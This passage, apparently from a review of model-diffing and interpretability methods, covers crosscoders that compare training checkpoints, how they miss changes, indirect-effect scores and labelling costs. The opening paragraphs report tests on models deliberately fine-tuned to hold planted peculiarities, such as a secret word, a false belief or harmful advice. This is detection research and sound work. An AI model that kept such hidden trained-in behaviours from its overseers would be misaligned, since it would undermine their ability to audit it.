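The researchers tried the method on ten models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, each fine-tuned to have a known peculiarity. Two treated a false fact as true, one was trained to keep a word secret, one favoured cats after training on lists of numbers, and six gave harmful advice after training on a narrow set of bad examples. A method succeeded if it found a feature that fired on relevant text and whose decoder vector changed the planted behaviour when added to or subtracted from the activations.

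| Method | Successes out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Delta-Crosscoder | 10 |
| Designated shared features | 6 |
| BatchTopK, 200 active features | 4 or 5 |
| BatchTopK, 400 active features | 4 |

The paper gives a total of four for the third method but lists five successes. With either count, the ordinary crosscoders missed about half of the changes, even though each model had been deliberately fine-tuned to have one. This is the most direct evidence so far that crosscoders often miss real changes. The reason Delta-Crosscoder does better is less clear, because the paper tests it without the fine-tuning data and with a larger dictionary, but not without the new loss.

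Unlike reserved entries, this approach doesn't seem to produce false differences. On two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the relative decoder norms of the non-shared features stayed between 0.492 and 0.506. But real changes could also produce small departures from 0.5. In the test without fine-tuning data, the most extreme feature reached only about 0.525, yet the method still found the planted behaviours. The usual cut-offs of 0.7 or 0.95 would have classed that feature as shared. For neighbouring checkpoints, a cut-off based on comparing two identical copies may therefore work better than the usual ones.

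### One direction that hides the rest

The papers on designated shared features, Dedicated Feature Crosscoders and Delta-Crosscoder all compare fine-tuned or separately trained models, not pretraining checkpoints. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) tests two pretraining checkpoints of Pythia-1.4B, from steps 71,000 and 143,000, and finds another way that changes can be missed.

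Massive activations are extremely large values that appear in a few dimensions at a few positions in a text, often the first. They can make a single direction, the first principal component, account for most of the variance in a layer. In the middle layer of Pythia-1.4B, that direction's share $w$ was about 96%. A dictionary that reconstructs this direction almost perfectly can have a high explained variance while reconstructing everything else badly. The fraction of variance left unexplained in the other directions is then about $1/(1-w)$ times the overall unexplained fraction, or 28 times in this case.

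A dictionary can also build one large component out of several features in many ways, and the random seed determines which it learns. Delisle and Tan trained crosscoders with 8,192 features on the two checkpoints and ranked the features by how much removing each one hurt reconstruction. Only 2.7% of the top 50 had a match in a run with another seed, compared with about 70% of all features. A researcher who began with the top-ranked features would mostly be studying features that don't reappear with another seed.

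Their solution is to remove the dominant direction from each checkpoint's activations before reconstruction and add it back afterwards. The share of the top 50 features with a match then rose to 93%, and the error in reconstructing the rest of the activations fell by about a fifth. Removing a random direction instead didn't help. With an existing dictionary, researchers can get much of the benefit by leaving features aligned with the dominant direction out of the ranking. In ordinary autoencoders for Pythia-1.4B, editing features from the original top 50 never switched the model between "is" and "are" as the test required, while editing features from the corrected ranking did so 32% of the time.

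BatchTopK avoids most false exclusive features, but in single-model autoencoders it was prone to this seed problem, while ReLU with the usual sparsity penalty was not. Using BatchTopK and also removing the dominant direction might avoid both problems.

The dominant direction's share of the variance also depends on the length of the text. In a test on Pythia-160M, it was 88% in 128-token passages but only 33% in 2,049-token ones. The crosscoder experiments used passages of at most 128 tokens, so the problem may be milder for crosscoders trained on longer text. The problem probably also varies over pretraining, because the largest component of the same layer accounted for only about 4% of the variance in randomly initialized versions of Pythia-160M.

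The same experiments show how much the number of exclusive features depends on the settings. The table gives results for ReLU crosscoders whose penalty sums the decoder norms. A feature counts as exclusive if its relative decoder norm is below 0.1 or above 0.9.

| Penalty weight | Active features per token | Exclusive to step 71,000 | Exclusive to step 143,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 2,433 | 13.43% | 0.64% |
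| 0.003 | 756 | 0.15% | 0.08% |
| 0.01 | 73 | 0.10% | 0.02% |

The model seems to have lost more than 10% of its features or about 0.1%, depending on the penalty. The larger figure deserves little weight because it comes from a dictionary that uses 30% of its entries on every token, which is hardly sparse. TopK crosscoders found no exclusive features. We can't tell from these results whether the model gained and lost very few concepts in the second half of its training or the crosscoders missed most of the changes.

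### Measuring the miss rate

To measure how often crosscoders miss changes, researchers need changes they already know about, and simulated activations are an easy way to get them. *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (2026) tested a crosscoder whose entries are small blocks of numbers on simulated activations with 64 features shared by two models and 32 exclusive to each. The crosscoder often put a feature exclusive to one model in the same block as a feature exclusive to the other, an error that was visible only because the features were known in advance. If this happened with checkpoints, one concept vanishing and another appearing would look like a single block that persisted. The paper attributes the error to the use of blocks, so it may not affect ordinary crosscoders.

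Simulations leave out how a model learns, and the ten fine-tuned models learned their peculiarities from unusually concentrated data. A more realistic test would introduce concepts during pretraining. Researchers could choose 100 narrow topics, such as chess notation or knitting patterns, and filter them out of a small model's training data until step 100,000. They would then continue training two copies from that checkpoint, one with the topics restored and one without them.

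Real topics are better than invented ones here, because a crosscoder can only learn concepts that occur in its training text. Rare topics could still be a problem, because a concept that occurs on one token in 10 million would appear only about 80 times in the 800 million tokens that Ge and colleagues used.

Probes at later checkpoints would show which concepts the model had learned, and the run without the topics would show which changes would have happened anyway. Another team, unaware of the topics, would train crosscoders on checkpoints from before and after step 100,000 and list the features that appeared. If they found 60 of 100 learned concepts, the miss rate would be 40%, with a 95% interval of roughly 30% to 50%.

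Recording how each concept was missed would also help identify the cause. If no feature fires on chess notation, the dictionary may be too small. If a feature fires on it but has similar decoder norms at both checkpoints, the cut-off may be too strict, or the model may already have had a related concept. If one feature fires on chess, knitting and several other new topics, the likely cause is competition for dictionary space.

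## Whether a change in features changes what the model does

A crosscoder could find every new concept without showing whether the model uses them. A decoder norm measures how strongly a feature is present in one layer's activations, but later layers may not use that feature. At step 512, for example, Pythia-6.9B encoded the subject's number but didn't yet use it to choose verbs, so a plural feature could have had a large decoder norm and no influence on the verb. To find out whether a feature matters, researchers remove it and see how the model's answers change.

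### The effect of removing a feature

Bayazit and colleagues score an answer by comparing the probabilities of the wrong and correct next tokens:

$$m(x) = \log\frac{p(\text{wrong token}\mid x)}{p(\text{correct token}\mid x)}.$$

A lower score is better. The indirect effect of feature $i$ at a checkpoint is the rise in this score when its activation is set to zero:

$$\text{IE}_i = m(x \mid f_i = 0) - m(x).$$

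Suppose that after "The octopi", a model gives "have" a probability of 0.6 and "has" 0.2. The score is $\log(0.2/0.6)$, or −1.10. If removing the plural feature changes both probabilities to 0.4, the score rises to 0, so the indirect effect is 1.10. A negative effect means the feature was pushing the model towards the wrong verb.

Measuring exactly how removing each feature changes the score takes a separate run for every feature. Gradients take less computation, because one backward pass gives the slope of the score with respect to every feature's activation. But the slope at a single point can misstate the effect of removing a feature. For example, a feature might lower the score by 1 as its activation rises from 0 to 1 and have no further effect above that. At an activation of 3 the slope is zero, although removing the feature would raise the score by 1.

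Integrated gradients reduce this problem by averaging the slope at several points between zero and the actual activation:

$$\widehat{\text{IE}}_i = (0 - f_i)\cdot\frac{1}{N}\sum_{\alpha}\left.\frac{\partial m}{\partial f_i}\right|_{\alpha f_i}, \qquad \alpha = 0,\ \tfrac{1}{N},\ \dots,\ \tfrac{N-1}{N}.$$

Bayazit and colleagues use ten points. In the example, these are 0, 0.3, 0.6 and so on up to 2.7. The slope is −1 at the four points below 1 and zero at the rest, so the average slope is −0.4 and the estimate is 1.2, which is close to the true effect of 1.

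The relative indirect effect, or RelIE, then compares checkpoints in the same way as the relative decoder norm:

$$\text{RelIE}_i = \frac{|\widehat{\text{IE}}{}_i^{c_2}|}{|\widehat{\text{IE}}{}_i^{c_1}| + |\widehat{\text{IE}}{}_i^{c_2}|}.$$

With three checkpoints, each gets its own share of the total:

$$\text{RelIE}_i^{c} = \frac{|\widehat{\text{IE}}{}_i^{c}|}{|\widehat{\text{IE}}{}_i^{c_1}| + |\widehat{\text{IE}}{}_i^{c_2}| + |\widehat{\text{IE}}{}_i^{c_3}|}.$$

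One feature in a crosscoder for Pythia-1B fires on plural nouns for people, such as "students" and "bloggers". Its shares of the total effect across three checkpoints are 0.02 at 1 billion training tokens, 0.68 at 4 billion and 0.30 at 286 billion. Effects of 0.004, 0.136 and 0.060, for example, would produce these shares. The feature therefore has its largest effect at the middle checkpoint and less than half that effect at the last one.

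RelIE doesn't show whether a feature matters much, because effects ten times as large at both checkpoints would give the same shares. It also leaves out the sign of the effects, so a feature that helps at one checkpoint and does equal harm at the other has a RelIE of 0.5, the same as one that helps equally at both.

### From word endings to grammar

In a paper presented at ACL in July 2026, Bayazit and colleagues applied this method to Pythia-1B, OLMo-1B and the multilingual BLOOM-1B. They trained each crosscoder, with 16,384 features, on the middle layer's activations for 400 million tokens. The text came from the model's own training data or, for BLOOM, from a similar mixture of ten languages. They chose checkpoints where accuracy or the average similarity of activations changed sharply.

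| Model | Training tokens at the chosen checkpoints |
|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 128 million, 1 billion, 4 billion, 286 billion |
| OLMo-1B | 2 billion, 4 billion, 33 billion, 3 trillion |
| BLOOM-1B | 550 million, 6 billion, 55 billion, 341 billion |

They trained crosscoders on neighbouring pairs and on the last three checkpoints of each model. For each checkpoint, they labelled the ten features with the largest indirect effects on agreement by reading the passages on which they fire most. The annotators didn't see the RelIE scores, so an expectation that late features would be more abstract couldn't bias their labels.

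In Pythia, the features that matter at 128 million tokens include detectors for the word endings "-ese" and "-ara". At 1 billion tokens, they include detectors for "man", "woman" and nouns ending in "-ists". By 4 billion, one feature detects nouns that follow plural quantifiers such as "many" and "most". Features specific to the final checkpoint detect nouns formed from verbs, such as "reactions", and prepositions. Bayazit and colleagues conclude that the model moves from recognising particular tokens to recognising grammatical patterns.

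The full lists are more mixed. Of the nine features specific to Pythia's final checkpoint in the three-checkpoint comparison, two detect newlines, three detect names and one has no clear interpretation. In OLMo, a detector for nouns formed from verbs is specific to the earliest of the three checkpoints, the reverse of Pythia's order. Of the seven features specific to OLMo's final checkpoint, three detect newlines and two have no interpretation. The trend is plausible, but ten features per checkpoint are too few to establish it.

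A feature can have a large share of its effect at the 1-billion-token checkpoint without enabling the model to get subject-verb agreement right. That checkpoint is Pythia's step 512, when, according to *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Pythia-1B preferred singular verbs whatever the subject. In pairs like "The key to the cabinet" and "The keys to the cabinet", it chose the correct verb for both less than 2% of the time.

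### What changes after accuracy levels off

Pythia's accuracy barely changes between the checkpoints at 4 billion and 286 billion tokens. Many of the 100 features with the largest effects matter at both checkpoints, but many others have nearly all their effect at only one. Bayazit and colleagues take this as evidence that the model keeps reorganising after it has learned the task.

Their crosscoders use the penalty that can make shared concepts look exclusive, so this evidence would be weak on its own. But *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* reaches a similar conclusion without a dictionary, working directly with neurons and with attention heads, the parts of a model that carry information from one token to another.

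Pythia-1B got 99.0% of the pairs right at step 2,000 and 94.8% at the end of training. At first, two attention heads in the last layer carried the subject's number to the position where the model predicts the verb. By step 18,000, a head two layers earlier had become the most important, and it remained so. None of the ten Pythia-410M runs had the same three leading heads at the end as at step 2,000.

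The neurons were more stable. The paper looked for the smallest group of neurons at the subject's position that controlled at least half of the model's preference for the correct verb. In Pythia-1B, this group had 42 neurons at step 8,000 and 21 at step 18,000. All 21 were among the earlier 42, and 18 were still in the group at the end of training. Much of the later change was therefore in how the model routed and used information about grammatical number, while many of the neurons handling it stayed the same.

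A crosscoder trained on the middle layer might give a number feature the same decoder norm throughout this change. The feature's indirect effect could still rise or fall, because it depends on how the later layers use the feature. This is the best argument for measuring effects as well as norms.

### Features shared between languages

In BLOOM, Bayazit and colleagues looked for features that start out specific to one language and later serve several. At 550 million tokens, one important feature detects the French conjunction "et". By 6 billion, another detects words like "who" and "that" in five languages. They identified a feature's languages from the passages on which it fires, but the crosscoder gives each feature a single activation for all checkpoints. A Portuguese passage may therefore be included because a later checkpoint made the feature fire there.

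They also counted how many of the ten most important features for agreement each pair of languages shared. For number agreement, the overlap among English, French, Spanish and Portuguese was moderate at 6 billion tokens, dipped slightly at 55 billion and was much higher at 341 billion. Accuracy was similar at the last two checkpoints, so a benchmark would not reveal this change either. Hindi shared fewer features with the other languages, and those were mostly for punctuation. Its verbs can agree with the object as well as the subject, and it made up only 2% of BLOOM's training data, compared with 15% for French.

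The researchers attribute the late increase partly to shared grammar, but their labels provide little support for this. The English and French lists share at least seven features specific to the final checkpoint. Two of these detect punctuation or brackets, and the annotators couldn't interpret the other five. The model may well process the two languages more similarly by then, but it isn't clear that shared grammar is the reason.

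### Comparing effects with decoder norms

To test RelIE, Bayazit and colleagues took the ten features with the largest estimated effects on each of four kinds of agreement sentence. They removed the features one at a time at both checkpoints and ranked them by the ratio of the actual effects at the two checkpoints. They checked how well RelIE and the relative decoder norm predicted this ranking. The table shows rank correlations, averaged over the four kinds of sentence.

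| Checkpoints compared | Relative decoder norm | RelIE |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B, 128 million and 1 billion | 0.710 | 0.957 |
| Pythia-1B, 1 billion and 4 billion | 0.870 | 0.937 |
| Pythia-1B, 4 billion and 286 billion | 0.781 | 0.942 |
| OLMo-1B, 2 billion and 4 billion | 0.925 | 0.971 |
| OLMo-1B, 4 billion and 33 billion | 0.941 | 0.915 |
| OLMo-1B, 33 billion and 3 trillion | 0.797 | 0.932 |

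For Pythia, the overall averages are 0.945 for RelIE and 0.787 for the norm. For OLMo, the paper reports 0.952 and 0.843, but its twelve individual results for each score average 0.939 and 0.888, which roughly halves RelIE's advantage.

RelIE should do best on this test almost by definition. If $r$ is the ratio of the later effect to the earlier one, RelIE estimates $r/(1+r)$, which always rises with $r$, so with perfect estimates of the effects the correlation would be exactly 1. The test therefore shows that integrated gradients estimate removal effects well, but not that RelIE finds more meaningful features, especially since the researchers used estimated effects to choose the features.

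The norm's result is more surprising, because nothing about agreement goes into calculating it. The crosscoder's design helps explain why it does so well. Removing a feature subtracts its activation times its decoder vector, and the activation is the same at both checkpoints. If $g^c$ is how strongly the score responds to a small change along the feature's direction at checkpoint $c$, then approximately

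$$\frac{|\text{IE}_i^{c_2}|}{|\text{IE}_i^{c_1}|} \approx \frac{\|W_{\text{dec},i}^{c_2}\|_2}{\|W_{\text{dec},i}^{c_1}\|_2}\cdot\frac{|g^{c_2}|}{|g^{c_1}|}.$$

The relative decoder norm depends on the ratio of a feature's decoder norms at the two checkpoints, while RelIE also reflects the change in how later layers respond to the feature. If a feature's norm is 2.0 at both checkpoints but the response rises from 0.05 to 0.5, the relative decoder norm is 0.5 and RelIE is about 0.91. When the two scores disagree like this, the model may well have already represented the feature at the first checkpoint and begun to use it only by the second.

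The biggest disagreement in the results fits this idea. Between 128 million and 1 billion tokens, on sentences such as "The granddaughters of every customer", the norm's correlation was 0.316, compared with 0.934 for RelIE. During this period, probes could already read the subject's number, but the model didn't yet use it. This is only weak evidence, because a correlation based on ten features is imprecise.

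### How far to trust the late features

Removing a feature can only show the importance of what the dictionary has captured. The table gives the added loss, in nats, for the crosscoders that cover three checkpoints. The last column gives the final checkpoint's added loss when the crosscoder covers only the last two checkpoints.

| Model | Earliest of three | Middle | Final | Final, two-checkpoint crosscoder |
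|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.54 | 0.48 |
| OLMo-1B | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.43 | 0.35 |
| BLOOM-1B | 0.13 | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.18 |

An added loss of 0.54 multiplies the probability of the correct next token by about 0.58 on average, so the final Pythia model relies on a lot that its dictionary leaves out. A dictionary that covers only two checkpoints reduces the added loss a little, so sharing the dictionary among three is not the main cause of that loss. A larger dictionary might help more, since 16,384 features is only eight times the number of dimensions in Pythia-1B's activations.

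If removing a late feature changes the model's answers, the feature contains something the model uses, regardless of how much loss the reconstructions add. But the list of late features is probably incomplete, especially at the final checkpoint. The dictionary may also capture only part of a late concept, in which case removing the feature would understate the concept's effect. Measuring agreement accuracy with the reconstructions in place would help, because the loss on ordinary text doesn't show how much of the missing information concerns agreement.

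### A few dozen features that control agreement

Ge and colleagues connected features to behaviour across all 32 of their Pythia-160M checkpoints, using the dictionary with 98,304 features. Where possible, they compared each sentence $x$ with a changed version $\tilde{x}$, such as one with a singular subject instead of a plural one. A feature's score is then

$$\text{attr}_i = \big[f_i(x) - f_i(\tilde{x})\big]\cdot\frac{\partial m}{\partial f_i},$$

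with the gradient again averaged over ten points. Here $m$ is the difference between the model's raw scores for the two answers.

Unlike setting a feature to zero, this method gives a score of zero to any feature that fires equally on both versions, even if the model would do badly without it. It may be better for finding features that carry the subject's number. It could also filter out some of the newline detectors on Bayazit and colleagues' lists, which may affect the model's performance without distinguishing singular from plural.

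Ge and colleagues ranked features by their average score over 1,000 examples and all the checkpoints. They then removed the top features in one test and all the other features in a second. On agreement tasks, removing a few tens of top features was enough to disrupt performance, and keeping only a few tens was enough to recover it. Random sets of features had far less effect. The result also held for two other Pythia-160M seeds and a GPT-2 model, using smaller dictionaries.

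For sentences like "The teachers near the desk are", two features for plural nouns emerged first, and features for the phrase between the subject and the verb emerged later. One of the later features marks both compound subjects and these phrases. Two others mark where the phrase ends, the second more accurately than the first. Each of these three was the most important feature at a different stage of training.

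The researchers interpret this as the model replacing parts of its mechanism, but temporal splitting could produce the same pattern. The two features that mark the end of the phrase might be one concept that gradually became more precise. Splitting was also most severe in this dictionary. The changes in attention heads make real replacement plausible, although they come from larger Pythia models and later layers. Comparing the features' decoder vectors and firing patterns at the checkpoints where one takes over from another would help settle the question.

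### When the important features vary

The method worked less well on indirect object identification, where the model reads "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary". Removing the top features badly hurt performance, but keeping only those features didn't restore it. Ge and colleagues suggest that the task requires many features to interact, and that the features separating the two names are only some of them.

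Li and Subramani (2026) offer another possible explanation in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*. They used sparse autoencoders on Gemma 2 2B and found 256 features that were important in at least half of their examples of this task. Removing all 256 left accuracy at 100%, but removing the most important features for each example lowered the log-probability of the correct name by 12 to 20 nats. They conclude that the common features represent the sentence template, while the features that select the name differ between examples.

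An average over examples would tend to miss such features. A feature that represents "Mary" matters only when Mary is in the sentence, so it ranks below one that matters a little in every example. This can't be the whole explanation for Ge and colleagues' result, because removing their top features did hurt performance. But it is a reason to examine a feature's effects on individual examples before deciding that it has no role.

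Features seem fairly specific to a task. Across six tasks, Li and Subramani found that removing a task's own features lowered its accuracy, as a percentage of baseline, by an average of 28 points more than removing another task's features did. They found no such gap for whole attention heads and feed-forward blocks. Crosscoder studies should include the same control, because a feature that affects agreement might affect almost everything the model does.

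Testing features one at a time can also miss those that can substitute for each other. If either of two features is enough to signal a plural subject, removing one may have no effect while removing both causes errors. *Features have life history. And we should care* found that removing persistent features together revealed an importance that removing them one at a time had not.

### The return of the named target

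Measuring effects on agreement requires choosing agreement in advance, a limitation of probes that crosscoders were supposed to avoid. A feature that tracks who is speaking in a dialogue, for instance, might have no effect on agreement and so never appear on the list. The choice of test sentences also matters. One of BLOOM's most important features detects words for "boss" in several languages, and Bayazit and colleagues suspect it ranks so high because the noun is common in their test sentences.

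The method still finds more than a probe would, because the researcher only has to name a behaviour, not the concepts behind it. Nobody had to guess that prepositions or the ends of phrases would matter for agreement, as someone would have had to do before probing for either.

Researchers could measure each feature's effect on next-token loss in ordinary text, so that they wouldn't have to choose a behaviour to test. Rare features would need special treatment because averaging over all tokens makes their effects look tiny. If a feature fires on one token in 100,000 and removing it raises the loss there by 1 nat, its average effect is only 0.00001 nats per token. Averaging only over the tokens where it fires would give 1 nat, but would miss effects on later tokens. Researchers could use the crosscoder to decide which features to measure, by listing those whose norms or directions changed,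 but they would still have to work out what each feature represents.

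## What it costs to train the dictionary and label its features

A linear probe for subject number in Pythia-6.9B has 4,096 weights and a constant. A crosscoder has an encoder vector and a decoder vector for every feature at every checkpoint. Leaving out the small bias terms, its number of weights is therefore

$$2 \times \text{features} \times \text{activation width} \times \text{checkpoints}.$$

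| Model studied | Features | Activation width | Checkpoints | Crosscoder weights | Compared with the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 16,384 | 2,048 | 3 | 0.2 billion | a fifth |
| Pythia-160M | 98,304 | 768 | 32 | 4.8 billion | 30 times |
| Pythia-6.9B | 32,768 | 4,096 | 32 | 8.6 billion | 1.2 times |

The crosscoder for Pythia-6.9B looks modest in size relative to its model only because it has eight features per dimension, compared with 128 in the one for Pythia-160M. With 128 features per dimension, the Pythia-6.9B crosscoder would have 524,288 features and about 137 billion weights.

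Training takes several times as much memory as storing the weights. Each weight also needs a gradient and two running averages, which the usual optimiser, Adam, keeps. In 32-bit precision, this comes to 16 bytes per weight, or about 77 GB for the Pythia-160M crosscoder, which nearly fills an 80 GB A100 (a data-centre GPU) before counting activations. Ge and colleagues therefore split the training across several processes. Each process handles the encoders and decoders for some of the checkpoints, and the processes add up their encoder outputs to get the shared feature activations. This divides the memory use among the processes but doesn't reduce the total.

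Storing the activations for 800 million tokens from 32 checkpoints, at 16 bits per number, takes about 39 terabytes for Pythia-160M and about 210 terabytes for Pythia-6.9B. A training program can instead produce the activations in batches and delete them after use.

### Training time

A common rule of thumb is that training takes six arithmetic operations per weight per token. By that rule, training the Pythia-160M crosscoder took about 8% as much computation as pretraining the model. The share was about 0.3% for Pythia-6.9B, because pretraining a larger model takes much more computation.

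For the larger model, collecting the activations probably takes the most computation. Running a token through a model takes about two operations per weight, and each token has to be run through 32 checkpoints, up to the middle layer. This takes roughly four times as much computation as training the dictionary. For Pythia-160M, it takes only about a tenth as much as training. Separate autoencoders need the same activations, so using them instead wouldn't save this computation.

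For smaller comparisons, Bayazit and colleagues estimate that training a crosscoder with 16,384 features on one A100 took about 6 hours for two checkpoints of a one-billion-parameter model, and about 12 hours for three. They trained crosscoders on three pairs and one triplet of checkpoints for each of three models, with three random seeds each time, so the whole study would have taken about 270 GPU-hours, which a university group can afford. They expect difficulties comparing many checkpoints of models above 7 billion parameters, and suggest processing the checkpoints one at a time and adding up their contributions.

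Label-free scores take much less compute. Once the activations are available, computing CKA between two checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B on 10,000 tokens takes about a trillion operations, which an A100 can do in less than a second. Training the crosscoder takes about 40 million times as many operations, though it covers 32 checkpoints and returns a list of features instead of one number.

### Is sharing a dictionary wasteful?

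A crosscoder with $F$ features has as many weights as a set of separate autoencoders, one per checkpoint, with $F$ features each. The two approaches should be compared by how well they use the same amount of computation.

Lindsey and colleagues compared one crosscoder with 18 autoencoders across the layers of an 18-layer model. For the same total number of features, the crosscoder had a much lower loss, but it needed about twice as much training computation to reach the same loss as the autoencoders. They also tried to save computation by letting each feature cover only a few neighbouring layers. This performed about as well as a smaller, unrestricted crosscoder trained with the same amount of computation.

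The twofold disadvantage may not apply to checkpoints. Ge and colleagues' crosscoder matched separate autoencoders on explained variance and sparsity, and training it should have taken about as much computation as training them. The twofold figure is based on loss, so the two results don't directly conflict. Still, the computation needed for training doesn't seem to be a strong reason to prefer separate autoencoders for checkpoints.

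Sharing one dictionary across checkpoints also greatly reduces the labelling. Thirty-two separate autoencoders with 98,304 features each would have more than three million features in total. Matching features across the autoencoders would reduce the number of labels needed, but every failed match would add another.

### A dictionary of the readout

*Learning to Read Out* doesn't need to collect activations, because the readout weights are already in the checkpoint files. In its method, parameter-trajectory crosscoding, each token in the vocabulary supplies one training example, which consists of its readout row at all 32 checkpoints.

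Pythia-6.9B has 50,432 such rows. At 16 bits per number, they take up about 13 GB for all the checkpoints, compared with 210 terabytes for the activations. The dictionaries are still large, with 1.2 billion weights for Pythia-160M, 3.2 billion for Pythia-1B and 8.6 billion for Pythia-6.9B. The main saving comes from the data. Training the Pythia-160M dictionary took 300 passes over its 50,304 rows, or about 15 million examples, while Ge and colleagues used 800 million tokens.

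Fitting the dictionary took at most 12 GPU-hours for Pythia-1B and 16 to 32 GPU-hours for Pythia-6.9B. The probes and simpler baselines in the same study took between a few minutes and four hours, and some ran without a GPU. Bayazit and colleagues needed about as long for three checkpoints as the Pythia-1B fit took.

Using these dictionaries, the researchers dated the readout's main reorganization to between steps 512 and 1,600, which is 0.4% to 1.1% of the way through Pythia's training. The dictionaries add little for someone who only wants to know when the readout changed, because a measure that takes less compute gives almost the same date. For that measure, the researchers tracked how far the ten most important directions in the readout moved between neighbouring checkpoints, without any dictionary. The movement was greatest just before step 512, between steps 128 and 256 in the two smaller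 models and between steps 256 and 512 in Pythia-6.9B.

Its advantage is that it identifies the tokens and directions involved. In one test, the researchers decoded Pythia-1B's activations at step 1,000 with the dictionary's reconstruction of the final readout and got the correct verb 90% of the time. Removing eight features reduced that to 49%, while keeping only those eight gave 94%.

The method can't directly detect changes in earlier layers. If the middle of the model starts to represent plural subjects at step 256, this dictionary doesn't change until the readout does. A concept that affects only intermediate calculations might never appear. When one attention head takes over a task from another, that also doesn't show up unless the readout changes in response.

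The readout can change without affecting the model's predictions. Just before the readout, the model multiplies each number in the activation by a learned gain. Doubling one gain and halving the matching column of the readout leaves every prediction the same, but it changes the readout's rows, which may change the features.

The explained variance of 81–92% also comes from the rows used to fit the dictionary, so it doesn't show how well the dictionary would describe new rows. It can overstate how faithful the reconstruction is. When the reconstructed readout replaced the real one at the end of training, the most likely next token stayed the same only about 70% of the time in Pythia-1B and Pythia-6.9B.

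### Writing a label

Some features, such as the detector for "-ists", are easy to label from their top passages. Another labelled feature fires on "man", usually as a singular noun but sometimes as part of a word such as "manned". One annotator might call it a word-piece detector and another a singular-noun detector, and the choice affects whether it counts as evidence of grammar. Bayazit and colleagues, who labelled these features, acknowledge that their labelling is partly subjective. They left features unlabelled when they found no clear interpretation, and they report that features from early checkpoints are generally harder to interpret.

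A language model can do the reading instead. Ge and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 read ten passages of about 100 tokens each for 100 features, rate each feature's complexity and summarise it in fewer than 20 words. Labelling all 98,304 features this way would mean reading somewhat more than 100 million tokens, which is feasible for a model, but it is harder to know how many of the labels are right.

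### How reliable automated labels are

A simple way to test a label is to ask people who have read only the label to predict where the feature fires. In *Explanations that Transfer* (2026), five medical experts did this for features of a medical search model. Their average judgement was right for 27 of 30 passages, with an AUROC of 0.92. In all three errors, the feature fired when the experts expected it not to. It fired in 15 of the passages, so the experts missed a fifth of these, which suggests that the labels were slightly too narrow. The researchers chose the features from the 60 with the best automated scores, so the result doesn't show how good a typical label is.

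People are too slow to test thousands of labels, so most studies use a language model as the judge. *C²R* (2026) compared GPT-5-mini with three human annotators on 30 features and found that their predictions matched 97.3% of the time. The correlation between human and model scores was lower, at 0.74. Match rates are easily high when most answers are the same, so the correlation may better show whether the judge can rank labels as people would.

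A more basic problem is that a judge can pass some tests without using the label. In a common test called fuzzing, the judge sees passages with certain tokens marked and decides whether they fit the label. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined 1,001 stored runs of this test for GPT-2 features. The software that built the test put an average of 3.6 marks in passages where the feature was inactive and 1.9 where it was active. A rule that was given the number of marks in the inactive passages and only counted marks reached a balanced accuracy of 0.969, compared with 0.838 for the language models that read the labels.

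Chen found no sign that the language models were using this shortcut. But a score of 0.838 is poor evidence for a description when a method that ignores the description scores higher. Another test, on 49 features, removed the cue from where a passage starts and ends. A judge predicted how strongly each token would activate the feature, and its predictions had an average correlation of 0.331 with the real activations when it had the right description, and 0.013 when it had another feature's. So the descriptions carry real information, but less than the usual scores suggest. Chen doesn't show that those scores rank dictionaries in the wrong order.

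Chen also cites two studies in which autoencoders trained on random transformers, or built with random feature directions, scored close to ordinary ones. Untrained Pythia models already have features that fire on a single token, and such a feature could get an excellent label score at step 0. A good score at an early checkpoint therefore can't show that the model has learned anything.

### What a feature responds to and what it does

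Labels based on a feature's top-activating passages describe only what makes it fire. In *From Input to Output*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) give the example of a feature that fires on words about cats but makes the model more likely to write "cute" or "lovely". They built an agent that tests both what activates a feature and how the feature affects the output. It writes prompts that should activate the feature and similar ones that should not, then strengthens the feature and records which next tokens become more likely.

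The agent's descriptions of what activates a feature scored 91.4% on a combination of those two kinds of prompt. Its pass or fail judgements about how the two sides connect agreed with one researcher's on 95.0% of 40 features and with another's on 92.5%. In 70.7% of the features with reliable descriptions of both sides, the two sides were not equivalent in meaning. A label taken from the top passages would therefore often leave out what the feature does.

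Labelling a crosscoder's features is harder than labelling an autoencoder's because a feature can activate on the same passages throughout training but have different effects at different checkpoints. For example, the model may start using a plural feature to choose verbs only partway through training. One description of what activates the feature may be enough, but its effects could need a separate description for each checkpoint. Testing new prompts also takes more compute, because the crosscoder's encoder needs the activations from every checkpoint.

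The agent used about 758,000 tokens per feature. At that rate, labeling 9,000 features would take 6.8 billion tokens, and labeling the largest Pythia-160M dictionary would take about 75 billion, not counting repeats for different checkpoints. It seems more sensible to write short descriptions for every feature and use an agent like this only on the few dozen that matter most to the conclusion.

### The reading load

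The Claude 3 Sonnet comparison produced about 9,000 exclusive features across the two models. Labeling them at one minute each would take one person 150 hours, or almost four working weeks. A second annotator, to check for subjectivity, would double the total hours.

One minute per feature is also a low estimate, because ten passages of 100 tokens contain about 750 English words, which take around three minutes to read at an ordinary pace. At that rate the total would be 450 hours, with no time for thinking about the hard cases. Reading the passages for all 98,304 features in the largest Pythia-160M dictionary would take 1,638 hours even at one minute each, which is most of a working year.

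Many of those hours would produce no label, because most exclusive features in the Claude comparison were hard to interpret. Some may be mixtures of several new concepts, which would be expected from the competition for dictionary space. Others may represent something real that has no short description in English. Reading more passages can help to interpret the mixtures, but perhaps not the others.

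### Choosing what to read first

The simplest way to reduce the labelling work is to sort features by relative decoder norm and start at the extremes. This puts concepts that clearly appeared or disappeared ahead of those that only strengthened, changed direction, or gained a new use. It also brings forward any features that the sparsity penalty has falsely made to look exclusive to one checkpoint.

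Sorting features by their effect on a task gives a short list tied to behaviour, but leaves out changes that don't affect that task. It also works badly when many features each contribute a little. In *Learning to Read Out*, eight readout features were enough for agreement, but for choosing the recipient of a gift, the contributions towards the right name were spread over 4,387 features. The top 50 would be only about 1% of them. This is an extreme case, because the model couldn't yet do the gift task at the step tested.

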